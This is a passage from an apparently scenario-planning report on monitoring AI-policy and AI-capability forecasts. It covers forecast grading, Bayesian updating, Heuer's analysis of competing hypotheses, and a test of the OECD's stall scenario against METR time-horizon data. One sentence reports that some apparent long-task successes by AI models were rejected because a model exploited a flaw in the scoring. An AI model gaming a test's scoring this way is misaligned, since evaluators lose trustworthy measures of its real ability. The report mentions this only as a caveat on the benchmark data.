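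Suppose Congress passes the law in 2027, a developer sues, and a court suspends the blocking power in December 2028. The agency can't lawfully block anything on the last day of the year, so the answer is again no, and the country is on path B or C unless an agreement with China is in force. That label is correct but could mislead the company, because an appeals court might restore the power within weeks. The judges' note should therefore say that the law exists and an appeal is pending. If the suspension protects only the developer that sued, the agency can still block everyone else's models and the answer is yes. Such a limited suspension is realistic because in June 2025 the Supreme Court limited courts' power to suspend a policy for people outside the case.

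In the third case, the agency has had its power for a year but has never used it. The answer is yes, because path A requires only a law that *lets* a regulator block a model. This requirement suits the company, which would have to deal with the regulator regardless of what had happened to other applicants.

Path B is stricter because it requires a state to enforce its law. The planners can define enforcement as the state having sued or fined a developer under a frontier AI law that is still in effect on the last day of 2028. Under this definition, an unused federal power still leads to path A, but an unused state law leads to path C. Anyone who wants to know how strictly the government regulates AI in practice can add an entry for the first model that the federal agency blocks or delays.

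### What went wrong with eleven survey questions

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast eleven measures of AI for the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI analysed the 421 participants' answers. The participants were an unusual group, since most worked in AI and were early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

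| Measure | At the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (expert solution = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk rating to medium | Low | 60% likely | Yes |
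| OpenAI raises its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to high | Medium | 30% likely | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion risk rating to high | Medium | 40% likely | Void |
| OpenAI raises its model autonomy risk rating to medium | Low | 65% likely | Yes |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

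The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks, but they expected only about half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. Some also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. The outcome fell within 87% of these ranges for SWE-Bench Verified, but only 58% for revenue.

Several outcomes are less reliable than they look in the table. OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025, so nobody could answer the question about it. A substitute source, such as an outside test of persuasion, might have made it answerable. OSWorld's outcome changed from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI published its analysis, and this change raised the median forecaster's error from about 6 points to 13. OSWorld's maintainers also replaced or altered most of its tasks in July 2025, so the scores at the start and end of the year came from rather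 different tests. An entry that relies on a benchmark should name the version.

It should name the tester too. The starting score on FrontierMath was OpenAI's own measurement of its o3 model, about 24%, but Epoch AI measured the final score. Epoch AI's best result for o3 was 18.7%, so progress over the year was 17 points from OpenAI's starting score or 22 from Epoch AI's. The RE-Bench outcome came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks that untested rivals might have scored higher. "The highest published score" is easy to record, but it also depends on which models have been tested.

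The revenue question used an outdated starting figure, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8 times. Tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, so the outdated baseline explains a small part of the error.

Under OpenAI's criterion for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, a model could reach the high rating either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many forecasters argued that the first was unlikely, and Epoch AI agrees, but the second alone was enough for the high rating.

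### Partial credit

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. A year later, its authors grade each prediction and explain the grade, without changing the original wording. Of 69 graded predictions from 2018 to 2025, they count 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

The success rate is 48% if only full hits count, 57% if partials count as half, and 67% if partials count fully. The choice of rule matters most for the predictions made in 2025, which had two hits, five partials and three misses. Their success rate is 20%, 45% or 70% under the same three rules.

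The paper warns readers to be suspicious of its "partial" grades, because the forecasters graded their own predictions. A prediction gets a partial when an event happened at the wrong size, a trend came about through the wrong actor, or a measurement approached a threshold without crossing it. These are very different outcomes for the company. If California gained the power to block frontier models and Congress did not, a prediction about federal power would have the right trend and the wrong actor. It might earn half a point, but the company would need lawyers in Sacramento instead of Washington. A monitoring team should record which part of the prediction failed rather than award points, which are for comparing forecasters.

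Events that occur after a forecast's deadline raise a similar problem. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. The report marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. The grade was fair because the forecast had a deadline, but a planner who stopped tracking the prediction in 2019 would have lost useful information. The log should keep the "no" and add the later date when the event occurs.

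No one can compare success rates without knowing how hard the predictions were. A forecaster who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen would score well without telling readers anything useful.

### When the wording leaves room for judgement

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who had come third in the AI Digest survey, made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing five of the tasks and about a 20% chance of managing the other five, which were harder. She scored the predictions on 13 August in *Hurtling through 2026*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol.

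Cotra's prediction that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad was easy to score, because several systems got full marks. The prediction that AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests was much harder. Fable thought that AI had probably done this without anyone documenting it, Sol thought that it probably had not, and Cotra leaned towards Sol but called the case unclear. Part of the trouble is that "can" doesn't specify whether the prediction requires a documented party or only the ability to organise one. If it required a documented party, the answer would have been no until somebody published one, whereas checking for ability would have required a test.

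Cotra had also given AI a 20% chance of writing, from scratch, a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue could publish. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs. Several people objected that the agents still could not explain their work well enough to write the paper. Cotra decided that AI had passed the test "in spirit", because she had mainly been thinking of the mathematics. She was open about this, but another judge could reasonably have decided that AI had not passed, because her forecast used the word "write".

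The wording also changed. In the January post on Planned Obsolescence, an AI system had to match a top player of the computer game Slay the Spire 2 after "some time" to learn it. The August version compared it with a top player who had been playing for 50 hours. AI fell short of both standards, so the change did not affect the score, but it could have.

### One revenue prediction, several verdicts

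In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on the approach of AGI. Aschenbrenner (2024) estimated when a "big tech company", such as Google, Microsoft or Meta, would reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue. "Very naively extrapolating" from $10 billion in early 2025, with revenue doubling every six months, he arrived at mid-2026. That date is slightly early, since three doublings give $80 billion by then and the trend would reach $100 billion only around September.

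He named no source, exact date or judge for the prediction, and it isn't clear how firmly he meant it. In March 2026 a reviewer who had an AI model do most of the checking called revenue the essay's clearest miss and put the best actual figure at $60 billion. A reader replied that this was within a factor of two with months still to go, and the reviewer agreed the rating was a bit harsh and changed the wording. Another reader thought Anthropic's revenue was only about $20 billion. Two years after the essay appeared, a second reviewer declined to count the prediction as a success but gave it no formal grade.

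More recent figures have not settled whether the prediction came true, because the answer depends on whose revenue counts. Read literally, the prediction failed badly. The writer Ed Zitron, quoted in beSpacific's *Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta to spend $1 trillion in 2027 on AI* (2026), puts Microsoft's annualised AI revenue at $37 billion in spring 2026 and complains that Google and Meta do not explain theirs.

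The result is still a miss even if any AI company counts. The best candidate is Anthropic, whose annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to more than $65 billion at the end of July, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* (2026).

However, Anthropic and OpenAI together had passed $100 billion by about August, when Yang Chen (2026), in a Chinese-language report on Anthropic's July revenue, put OpenAI above $40 billion. By that count, the prediction was a few weeks late, or correct if "mid-2026" includes August. Yang cautions that the two companies may calculate their figures differently.

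A careless judge could even have ruled that the prediction came true on time. Huamani (2026) reports in *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue* that revenue from Microsoft's cloud platform Azure passed $100 billion for the year ending in June 2026. But that figure includes sales of ordinary storage and computing.

Whether a revenue threshold has been met depends on the measure as well as the company. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*, explains that Anthropic calculates annualised revenue, or "run rate", by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. The result was about $71 billion on 30 September and $81 billion on 31 October. Multiplying the company's reported revenue for the September quarter by four gives only $68 billion. An entry with a threshold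 of $70 billion at the end of September would therefore be a yes by run rate but a no by quarterly revenue. At October's growth rate, the run rate would pass $100 billion before the end of December, about half a year late, but Anthropic warns that growth will slow, perhaps sharply.

News reports in September 2026 put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $70 billion. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected this to $50 billion. The higher figure had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. A judge who had already recorded that OpenAI had passed $60 billion would need a rule for such corrections. A sensible rule is to accept revisions for a fixed period, say 90 days after the deadline, and then close the entry.

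Read literally, Aschenbrenner's prediction was a miss. But he had expected revenue to grow fourfold each year, and by Epoch AI's figures the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew faster than that in 2025. He was about right on the speed of growth but wrong about which companies would earn the money. That error would matter much more to an investor in Microsoft than to a government estimating the size of the industry.

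Graders also choose which sentences to treat as predictions. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) credits Aschenbrenner's essay with foresight about AI data centres in the Gulf states, although Aschenbrenner was arguing against building them there. Dubach also finds most of the essay's political programme unfulfilled, including trillions of dollars from Congress. Some of that programme was a forecast and some was advice that governments did not take, so a grader who separated the two would count fewer political failures.

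### The cost of precision, and some remedies

Cotra chose some of her tasks because they were easy to specify, and she notes that this also makes them easier for AI. Her list may therefore overstate AI's ability at ordinary work. Epoch AI has a similar worry about RE-Bench, whose tidy tasks give quick feedback that most real research lacks. Criteria about laws can mislead in the same way. The judges can establish within minutes whether a law lets an agency block a model, but that does not show whether the agency has anyone capable of evaluating one.

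A precise poll can still measure the wrong thing. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, so the answers are convenient to record, but a person can be very worried about AI and still name the cost of living. Cotra would prefer to know how people rank AI among other issues, but is not aware of any regular poll on this. The share who name AI in Gallup's poll also depends on the period used. Cotra gives 1% for December 2025, while the AI Digest survey used an average of 0.625%.

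One remedy is to use several indicators for the same idea. To judge whether Congress treats AI regulation as a priority, the company could record whether a committee approves a bill with blocking power, whether Congress gives an AI regulator at least $100 million, and whether party leaders schedule a floor vote. It should decide in advance how many must occur, perhaps two of the three. The indicators should also have different causes, since three that all depend on the same committee chair are not much better than one.

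Another is to have two people judge each entry separately and report how often they agree. Simple agreement can look better than it is, because most signposts have not occurred at any given time and two inattentive judges would both write "no". *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of entries on which the judges agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two judges assess 20 entries. They agree on 4 yeses and 12 noes, and each also answers yes to two that the other rejects. They agree on 80% of the entries. But each judge says yes 30% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The four disputed entries probably need better wording.

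The judges must write down their answers before they see each other's. Two AI models can do a first pass cheaply, as Cotra's did, but they may have been trained on the same web pages and make the same mistakes. Someone also has to check the sources the models cite.

Finally, the team should keep a dated log of every check, including those that find nothing. If no state has opened a case by the end of 2027, the team should record that, because newspapers won't report it. When the planners find a flaw in an entry, they should add the new wording with a date and a reason, and keep the old wording visible. The new version should apply only to later events, though the judges can give the answer under both versions for events that have already happened.

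## What counts as evidence against a scenario

The company's lobbyist expects path A and keeps a file of evidence for it: the three bills now before Congress, speeches by worried senators, and polls showing that voters want more regulation of AI. The same evidence fits path B, because worried voters also elect state legislators and attorneys general, and path C, because Congress can discuss a subject for years without passing a law. The file therefore shows only that path A is possible, which nobody at the company disputed.

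Psychologists call this habit *confirmation bias*. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, list its usual forms: people ignore alternatives, look only for supporting evidence, draw conclusions from it, and barely change their minds when some of it proves false. The lobbyist could avoid most of this by asking how likely each item would have been on the other three paths.

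### Diagnosticity and the likelihood ratio

*Diagnosticity* is how well a piece of evidence separates one scenario from another. Its usual measure is the *likelihood ratio*, which for evidence E and paths A and B is

LR = P(E | A) / P(E | B)

Evidence can be weighed by dividing its probability under scenario A by its probability under scenario B. If the ratio is 1, the evidence is equally likely under both and doesn't help in choosing between them. A ratio of 4 favours A, and a ratio of ¼ favours B just as strongly. Evidence therefore counts against a scenario if it is less likely under that scenario than under its rivals, even if the scenario doesn't rule it out.

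Planners who refuse to assign probabilities to scenarios can still use likelihood ratios, because the ratio does not depend on how probable each scenario was beforehand.

### Bayes' rule on the four paths

Planners who do start with probabilities can update them with Bayes' rule. For scenarios H₁ to Hₙ, of which exactly one is true,

P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ) / [P(H₁) × P(E | H₁) + … + P(Hₙ) × P(E | Hₙ)]

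P(Hᵢ) is the *prior*, the probability before the evidence, and P(Hᵢ | E) is the *posterior*, the probability after it. To get the posteriors, the planners multiply each prior by the likelihood of the evidence and rescale the results to add up to 1.

Suppose that neither chamber of Congress has passed a bill with blocking power by 31 December 2027. On path A this would be fairly surprising, though Congress could still pass a law in 2028. On paths B and C it is what the company would expect. Path D falls in between, because a government that is about to limit training by agreement may want a domestic law to enforce the limit. With invented numbers, the calculation is:

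| Path | Prior | Likelihood of no vote | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.63 | 1.00 |

Path A loses more than half of its probability. Path D hardly changes, because its likelihood of 0.60 is close to the overall probability of the evidence, 0.63. Path B gains the most, but the evidence does not favour it over Path C, and B remains three times as probable as C. The company has to watch the states to distinguish between those two.

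A well-publicised Senate hearing on AI, by comparison, might have a likelihood of 0.95 on path A, 0.90 on B, 0.85 on C and 0.92 on D. The hearing would then raise path A from 30% to about 31%. The lobbyist would probably spend more of the week on it than on the missing vote, which nobody would report.

The planners can also work out in advance what the opposite result would do. If a chamber does pass such a bill by the end of 2027, path A rises to about 57%. They expect that with probability 0.37 and the non-event with probability 0.63, and

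0.37 × 0.568 + 0.63 × 0.143 = 0.30

which is the prior they started with. This is true of any evidence: the possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each result is, average out to the prior. A lobbyist who would treat a Senate vote as support for path A must therefore treat the lack of a vote as evidence against it. Anyone who says in December 2027 that Congress is "just taking its time" should have given the vote less weight too.

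The usual mistake in combining several pieces of evidence is counting the same fact more than once. For example, a bill that never leaves committee will not normally reach the floor. If planners have already updated on the lack of a committee vote, they cannot then apply the full likelihood ratio for the lack of a floor vote. They have to ask how likely the second fact was under each scenario *given the first*. It was almost certain under all of them, so it should barely change the planners' estimates.

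The likelihoods are judgements, and no archive of past AI laws exists to check them against, but a planner can vary them to see how much they matter. If the likelihood of no vote on path A were 0.10 instead of 0.30, the posterior would be 5% instead of 14%. If it were 0.50, the posterior would be 22%. Path A becomes less likely in all three cases, but the exact figure of 14% deserves little trust.

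### Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence analysts have a method for the same problem that needs no probabilities. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed the *analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH) to make analysts look for evidence against their favourite explanation. It became a standard part of their training after the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, when Congress required American agencies to use structured techniques. It has eight steps:

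1. Identify all the hypotheses. They should exclude one another and, if possible, leave no gaps.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows. Rate each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove the rows that do not help to separate the hypotheses.
5. Add up only the negative ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it is the most likely.
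6. Check whether the result depends on a few items that could be false or misread.
7. Report how the hypotheses compare, including the ones that lost.
8. Name future observations that would change the conclusion.

Working along the rows is the best part of the method because it makes the analyst compare each item with every hypothesis. The fourth step alone would remove most of the items in the lobbyist's file.

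The fifth step is more doubtful. Applied to the missing vote, it gives path A a score of −1 and the other three a score of 0, so B, C and D tie for first place. Under Bayes' rule, their probabilities are 57%, 19% and 10%. They tie because Heuer's method does not use priors, so it treats a verified agreement with China as just as likely at the outset as continued state enforcement.

Counting only negative ratings is less strange than it looks. Taking logarithms turns Bayes' rule into a sum:

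log posterior = log prior + log P(E₁ | H) + log P(E₂ | H) + … + a constant

for pieces of evidence that are independent within each scenario. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so every item lowers a hypothesis's score or, at best, leaves it unchanged. With equal priors, and with ratings that matched these logarithms, the hypothesis with the least evidence against it really would be the most probable.

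The ratings, however, do not match the likelihoods. Suppose an observation has a probability of 0.90 on path B and 0.45 on path C. An analyst could reasonably rate it consistent with both and delete the row. Three independent observations like this favour B over C by 2³, or 8 to 1, but the method would discard all of them. The scale is also too coarse for inconsistent evidence. It counts two mild inconsistencies as much as one strong one, although two observations with likelihoods of 0.5 count against a hypothesis far less than one with a likelihood of 0.01.

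A single event before a scenario's deadline is unlikely to rule the scenario out. The lack of a vote in 2027, for example, makes a federal law by the end of 2028 less likely but still possible. Heuer's rule may appeal to people partly because of the idea that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. That idea holds for "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes, but not for scenarios.

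### What the experiments found

ACH is widely used but has had few tests. Dhami and colleagues describe one by Lehner and colleagues (2008) with 24 people. ACH reduced confirmation bias among people with no experience of analysis but not among those with experience, partly because the experienced group showed less bias to begin with. The sample was too small for either result to be reliable.

Dhami and colleagues ran a better experiment with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had worked as analysts for 14 months on average. Everyone had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. Half of them, chosen at random, received half a day of training in ACH and used it on the problem, while the other half could use any approach they liked. They all knew the size of each tribe, 12 facts about the man, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe.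 Bayes' rule therefore gave the correct probabilities, which were 46% for the Conda tribe and 31% for the next most likely tribe.

| Result | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Took account of diagnosticity | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Gave two or more tribes the same rank | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
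| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

(Some rows leave out analysts whose notes were too incomplete to score.)

The method made no difference to accuracy, and it seems to have drawn attention away from the priors, which in this problem were the sizes of the tribes. The analysts also estimated the probability of each of the four tribes. These estimates should have added up to 100%, but their sum averaged 154% in the control group and 177% in the ACH group. The ACH group's estimates were off by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the control group, though with 50 people this difference could easily be chance.

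ACH did help analysts with one task, rating how useful each of the 12 facts was. The ACH group's ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a statistical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the control group. Analysts apparently learned from the method how to recognise diagnostic evidence but not how to combine it.

Later tests of ACH were also unfavorable. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) found no advantage for people who used the method. Its 227 participants received evidence from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work. The paper also cites an experiment by Whitesmith (2019) in which ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived.

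Defenders of ACH can fairly object that most of the British analysts did not follow it. Only five of the 25 counted the negative ratings alone, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides, which is arguably more sensible. So the experiment tested the training rather than Heuer's rule itself, but that is the relevant test for an organisation deciding whether to pay for the training. The ACH group was also no better at ranking the tribes, which weakens the defence that ACH is meant to rank hypotheses, not to give exact probabilities.

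Heuer recommended the method for groups, where a shared matrix can show colleagues exactly where they disagree and make the argument less personal. This is plausible but almost untested. Dhami and colleagues mention nine groups of three students, all of which used a collaborative version. The bias remained, especially in groups whose members already agreed, but there was no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the bias would otherwise have been worse.

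The tribe problem also supplied every hypothesis and every relevant fact. A scenario team has to find these itself, and a matrix may help. Dhami and colleagues reply that real problems are messier, so a method that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to do better on a real one. Their argument is reasonable for combining evidence but weaker for coming up with hypotheses, which the experiment did not test.

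On this evidence, the company should use Heuer's matrix to choose signposts and Bayes' rule to combine them, and check that the probabilities add up to 100%. Rescaling the British analysts' estimates to total 100% alone removed 35% of the error. The planners could also imagine how they would respond if the same evidence had pointed the other way, a simple exercise with somewhat better experimental support. The lobbyist could write down before the vote what its failure would mean.

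### Testing the OECD's stall

Few published scenarios are precise enough for this kind of test, but the OECD's "Progress Stalls" is. Hobbs and colleagues, who used information up to October 2025, describe a plateau that begins soon after 2025, so that the best AI systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They assume that the longest time horizon METR had measured will double once more and then stop growing, which gives a ceiling of four hours for software tasks at a 50% success rate.

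Their annex starts from the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, but gives it as 217 minutes in the text and 137 minutes in a table two pages later. The table is right, since METR puts GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. The "217" looks like "2 hours 17 minutes" with the units dropped. Doubling 137 minutes gives about 4.6 hours, so the four-hour ceiling comes from the correct number.

The other three OECD scenarios also have a rule for the time horizon. Starting each of them at 137 minutes in October 2025 gives the following values for November 2026:

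| Scenario | Rule | Implied horizon, November 2026 | OECD figure for mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Stops after one more doubling | 4.6 hours | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | About 7 hours | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | Doubles every seven months | About 8 hours | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | About 9 hours | More than a month |

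METR's measurements passed the ceiling before the OECD published it in February. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein from 3 January, already quotes 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. That value alone was weak evidence, since its confidence interval began below two hours. But the best model measured about 12 hours in February and up to 27 hours in November, almost six times the ceiling.

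The annex's chart of the four scenarios shows the horizon at an *80%* success rate. GPT-5 stood at 26 minutes on that measure, so the chart's ceiling is 52 minutes. METR's 27 hours is 31 times as long, but that ratio overstates the gap because the 27 hours is for a 50% success rate. Although METR's 80% figures do not cover the newest models, METR says that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. If the ratio between the two horizons is still what it was for GPT-5, a 50% horizon of 27 hours means an 80% horizon of about five hours, which is again about six times the ceiling.

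The units can also mislead. The two days that "Progress Slows" allows for 2030 are 48 hours, because the annex counts a month as 43,830 minutes and so uses 24-hour days. Someone who read them as working days might conclude that AI has already passed that mark, since METR's 27 hours is more than three working days. At the current pace, AI would reach 48 hours in about February 2027, more than three years early.

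The human times behind METR's horizons may be wrong by a factor of two or so, but an error that affects all models equally would not make the stall scenario consistent with METR's results. The OECD set the scenario's ceiling at twice GPT-5's horizon, so the ceiling would move too. The scenario allows a twofold increase, and METR has measured roughly a twelvefold one. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks. Their times would then be too short, and the true growth would be even faster than METR's figures suggest.

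Other errors favour the stall scenario. METR (2026) timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in its January set and estimated the times for the rest. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on those long tasks as illegitimate, for instance because the model had exploited a flaw in the scoring. These errors are good reasons to distrust the exact figure of 27 hours, but they are not nearly large enough to bring it below five hours.

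*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) raises a subtler doubt. It reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. But GPT-5's time horizon was already above 30 minutes, so this does not explain the growth since then.

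Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal units, unlike the Celsius scale, where one degree is the same amount of warmth at any temperature. Without equal units, he writes, nobody can establish that AI is improving exponentially or "hitting the wall". This is a problem for "Progress Slows", since a slowdown means that this year's improvement is smaller than last year's. It is much less of a problem for "Progress Stalls", because an observer can show that capabilities have changed just by finding that new models can do things the old ones could not.

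The evidence disconfirms a stall in software that began in late 2025. It does little to separate the other three scenarios, whose implied values for November 2026 differ by only two hours.

### When a new date is a fair revision

Someone who believed in the stall can reply that it will start later. Hobbs and colleagues compare the stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Someone who said in 1950 that speeds had levelled off would have been wrong for the next ten years, but speeds have stayed about the same for the more than sixty years since then.

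METR's measurements in 2026 cannot rule out a stall that begins in 2028. Nor can they rule out Slow Burn and Open Frontier, the UK Government Office for Science's two slower scenarios, in which progress slows by 2030. But both scenarios also describe AI that outperforms humans at only a minority of cognitive tasks, and each further year of rapid progress makes that outcome less likely, even if progress does slow by 2030.

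Moving a predicted date later is fair if the forecaster also becomes less confident that the event will happen. Suppose a hypothetical forecaster gives a 40% chance of a stall beginning by the end of 2029, with 10% for each year from 2026 to 2029. If 2026 passes without a stall, Bayes' rule removes that year and rescales the remaining probabilities. Each remaining year rises to about 11%, but the total falls to about 33%. If 2027 also passes without a stall, the total falls to 25%. A forecaster who still says 40% has moved the lost probability to later years without any new reason to expect a stall then.

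A new date should also follow from a cause that the forecaster can describe. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast written after METR's January update, attributes the recent fast progress to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Companies could increase spending on this quickly while it was a small part of their computing budget, but not once it had become a large part, so the forecast predicted slower progress in 2026 or 2027. The OECD annex similarly estimated that the computing power for this kind of training, which had been growing tenfold a year, would reach the limit of total training power around 2026 and then grow about fourfold a year. This explanation can be checked against what happens. So far, with 2026 nearly over, METR's trend has sped up.

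The explanation also predicts slower growth rather than a plateau, so anyone who uses it to defend the "Progress Stalls" scenario has switched to "Progress Slows" and should say so.

A scenario becomes immune to evidence when its defenders can always change the date or the measure. "AI progress will stall eventually" sets no date, so no observation could count against it. A defender of the stall might also change the measure, dismissing METR's tests and pointing to ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, and none met its standard for employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points to the gap between extrapolations from METR's chart and the much shorter horizons on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google.

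These findings matter to anyone deciding whether AI can replace staff, but they don't show whether progress has stalled, because performance can be low and still improving. Naam reports a change at OpenAI between June and October 2026, and the horizon on real work grew, though much more slowly than in the extrapolations. That is evidence against both the fastest scenarios and a complete stall.

Some evidence is too incomplete to count for or against a scenario. The meaning of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is disputed, and Anthropic removed from it most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders cannot see that evidence, so they cannot estimate how likely it would be under each scenario.

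The company can protect its own scenarios by writing down, next to each path, what would halve that path's probability and by when. Path A's probability would halve if there were no floor vote by the end of 2027. If the planners later decide that 2028 was always the more realistic year, they should keep the original entry, record the fall to 14%, and start the new version from that figure.

### When only part of a scenario fails

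Some claims in a scenario matter more than others. In the ten-step story from section 2, an accident leads to a federal law, and path A has a total probability of about 37.5%. If no accident happens, the story is ruled out, but path A only falls to 30%, the chance of a law by some other route. A clause that made federal regulation depend on Chinese consent might lower path A's probability far more, even though the story doesn't mention such a clause.

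Any of the four causes in section 3 could lead to "Progress Stalls". News that investors are still paying for data centres counts against one of them, a collapse in investment, but does little to rule out the others. METR's measurements are stronger evidence because they concern the outcome, which all four causes share.

Software time horizons concern only one part of the outcome in the OECD scenario. The scenario has separate time ceilings for seven kinds of task, including three minutes for using a computer and three minutes for controlling a simulated robot arm. In it, AI systems also continue to struggle with novel problems and do not learn new skills reliably. Growth in software horizons does not refute any of this. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who was not surprised that models still fall short on open-ended tasks in METR's latest tests.

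Hobbs and colleagues describe a variant, "AI as a Narrow Tool", in which AI improves at coding and mathematics but at nothing else. It fits the 2026 evidence better than the main scenario does. But it also assumes that AI still cannot link tasks together over long periods, which is hard to reconcile with AI's performance on software tasks that take a person 27 hours. The variant is useful as long as people treat it as a separate scenario with its own tests. If they use it to claim that the OECD's stall scenario was right after all, almost any result will fit either the main scenario or one of its variants.

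Planners can prevent this by marking the claims that define a scenario before they start monitoring. Path A has only one such claim, that a federal law lets a regulator block a model. The rest of the narrative is there to make the scenario easier to imagine.

### Warnings that prevent what they describe

Suppose the company's lawyers warn in 2027 that states will soon sue developers over poor incident reports. The warning circulates, every developer improves its reports, and no state sues. Under the recording criteria, the country is not on path B. But the warning may have been correct, and it may be why no state sued.

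Planners can account for this with Bayes' rule if they include the developers' response in the likelihoods. Suppose that, if the warning is right, there is an 80% chance of a lawsuit when developers do nothing and a 20% chance when they improve their reports. If the warning is wrong, the chance is 5% in either case. If no lawsuit follows and developers did nothing, the likelihood ratio for "right" against "wrong" is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, which is strong evidence that the lawyers were mistaken. If developers had improved their reports, the ratio would be 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, and the planners would have learned almost nothing.

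The British scenarios need the same care, because they assume no response by the UK government. If ministers retrain a million office workers and unemployment stays low, this does not show that Transformation Economy was a bad scenario. But British policy has little effect on how fast American companies improve their models, so it could not explain a wrong capability score.

People whose warnings were wrong can also use prevention as an excuse. Before 1 January 2000, governments and companies spent heavily to repair software that stored years as two digits. Very little failed when the date changed. The people who had done the work credited the repairs, while sceptics noted that countries such as Italy had spent much less and also had few problems. This is the right kind of comparison, though an imperfect one, since those countries may have depended less on old software and benefited from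 repairs made elsewhere. Anyone who claims that a warning prevented a harm should be able to name who acted, show that they acted in time, and point to a place where people did less and fared worse.

### A future that none of the scenarios contains

Bayes' rule divides probability only among the scenarios on the list, so one of them can end up with a high probability even if all of them are wrong. Suppose four scenarios have equal priors, and an observation has a likelihood of 0.001 under the first and 0.0001 under each of the others. The first scenario's probability rises to 77%, even though the observation was very unlikely under that scenario too.

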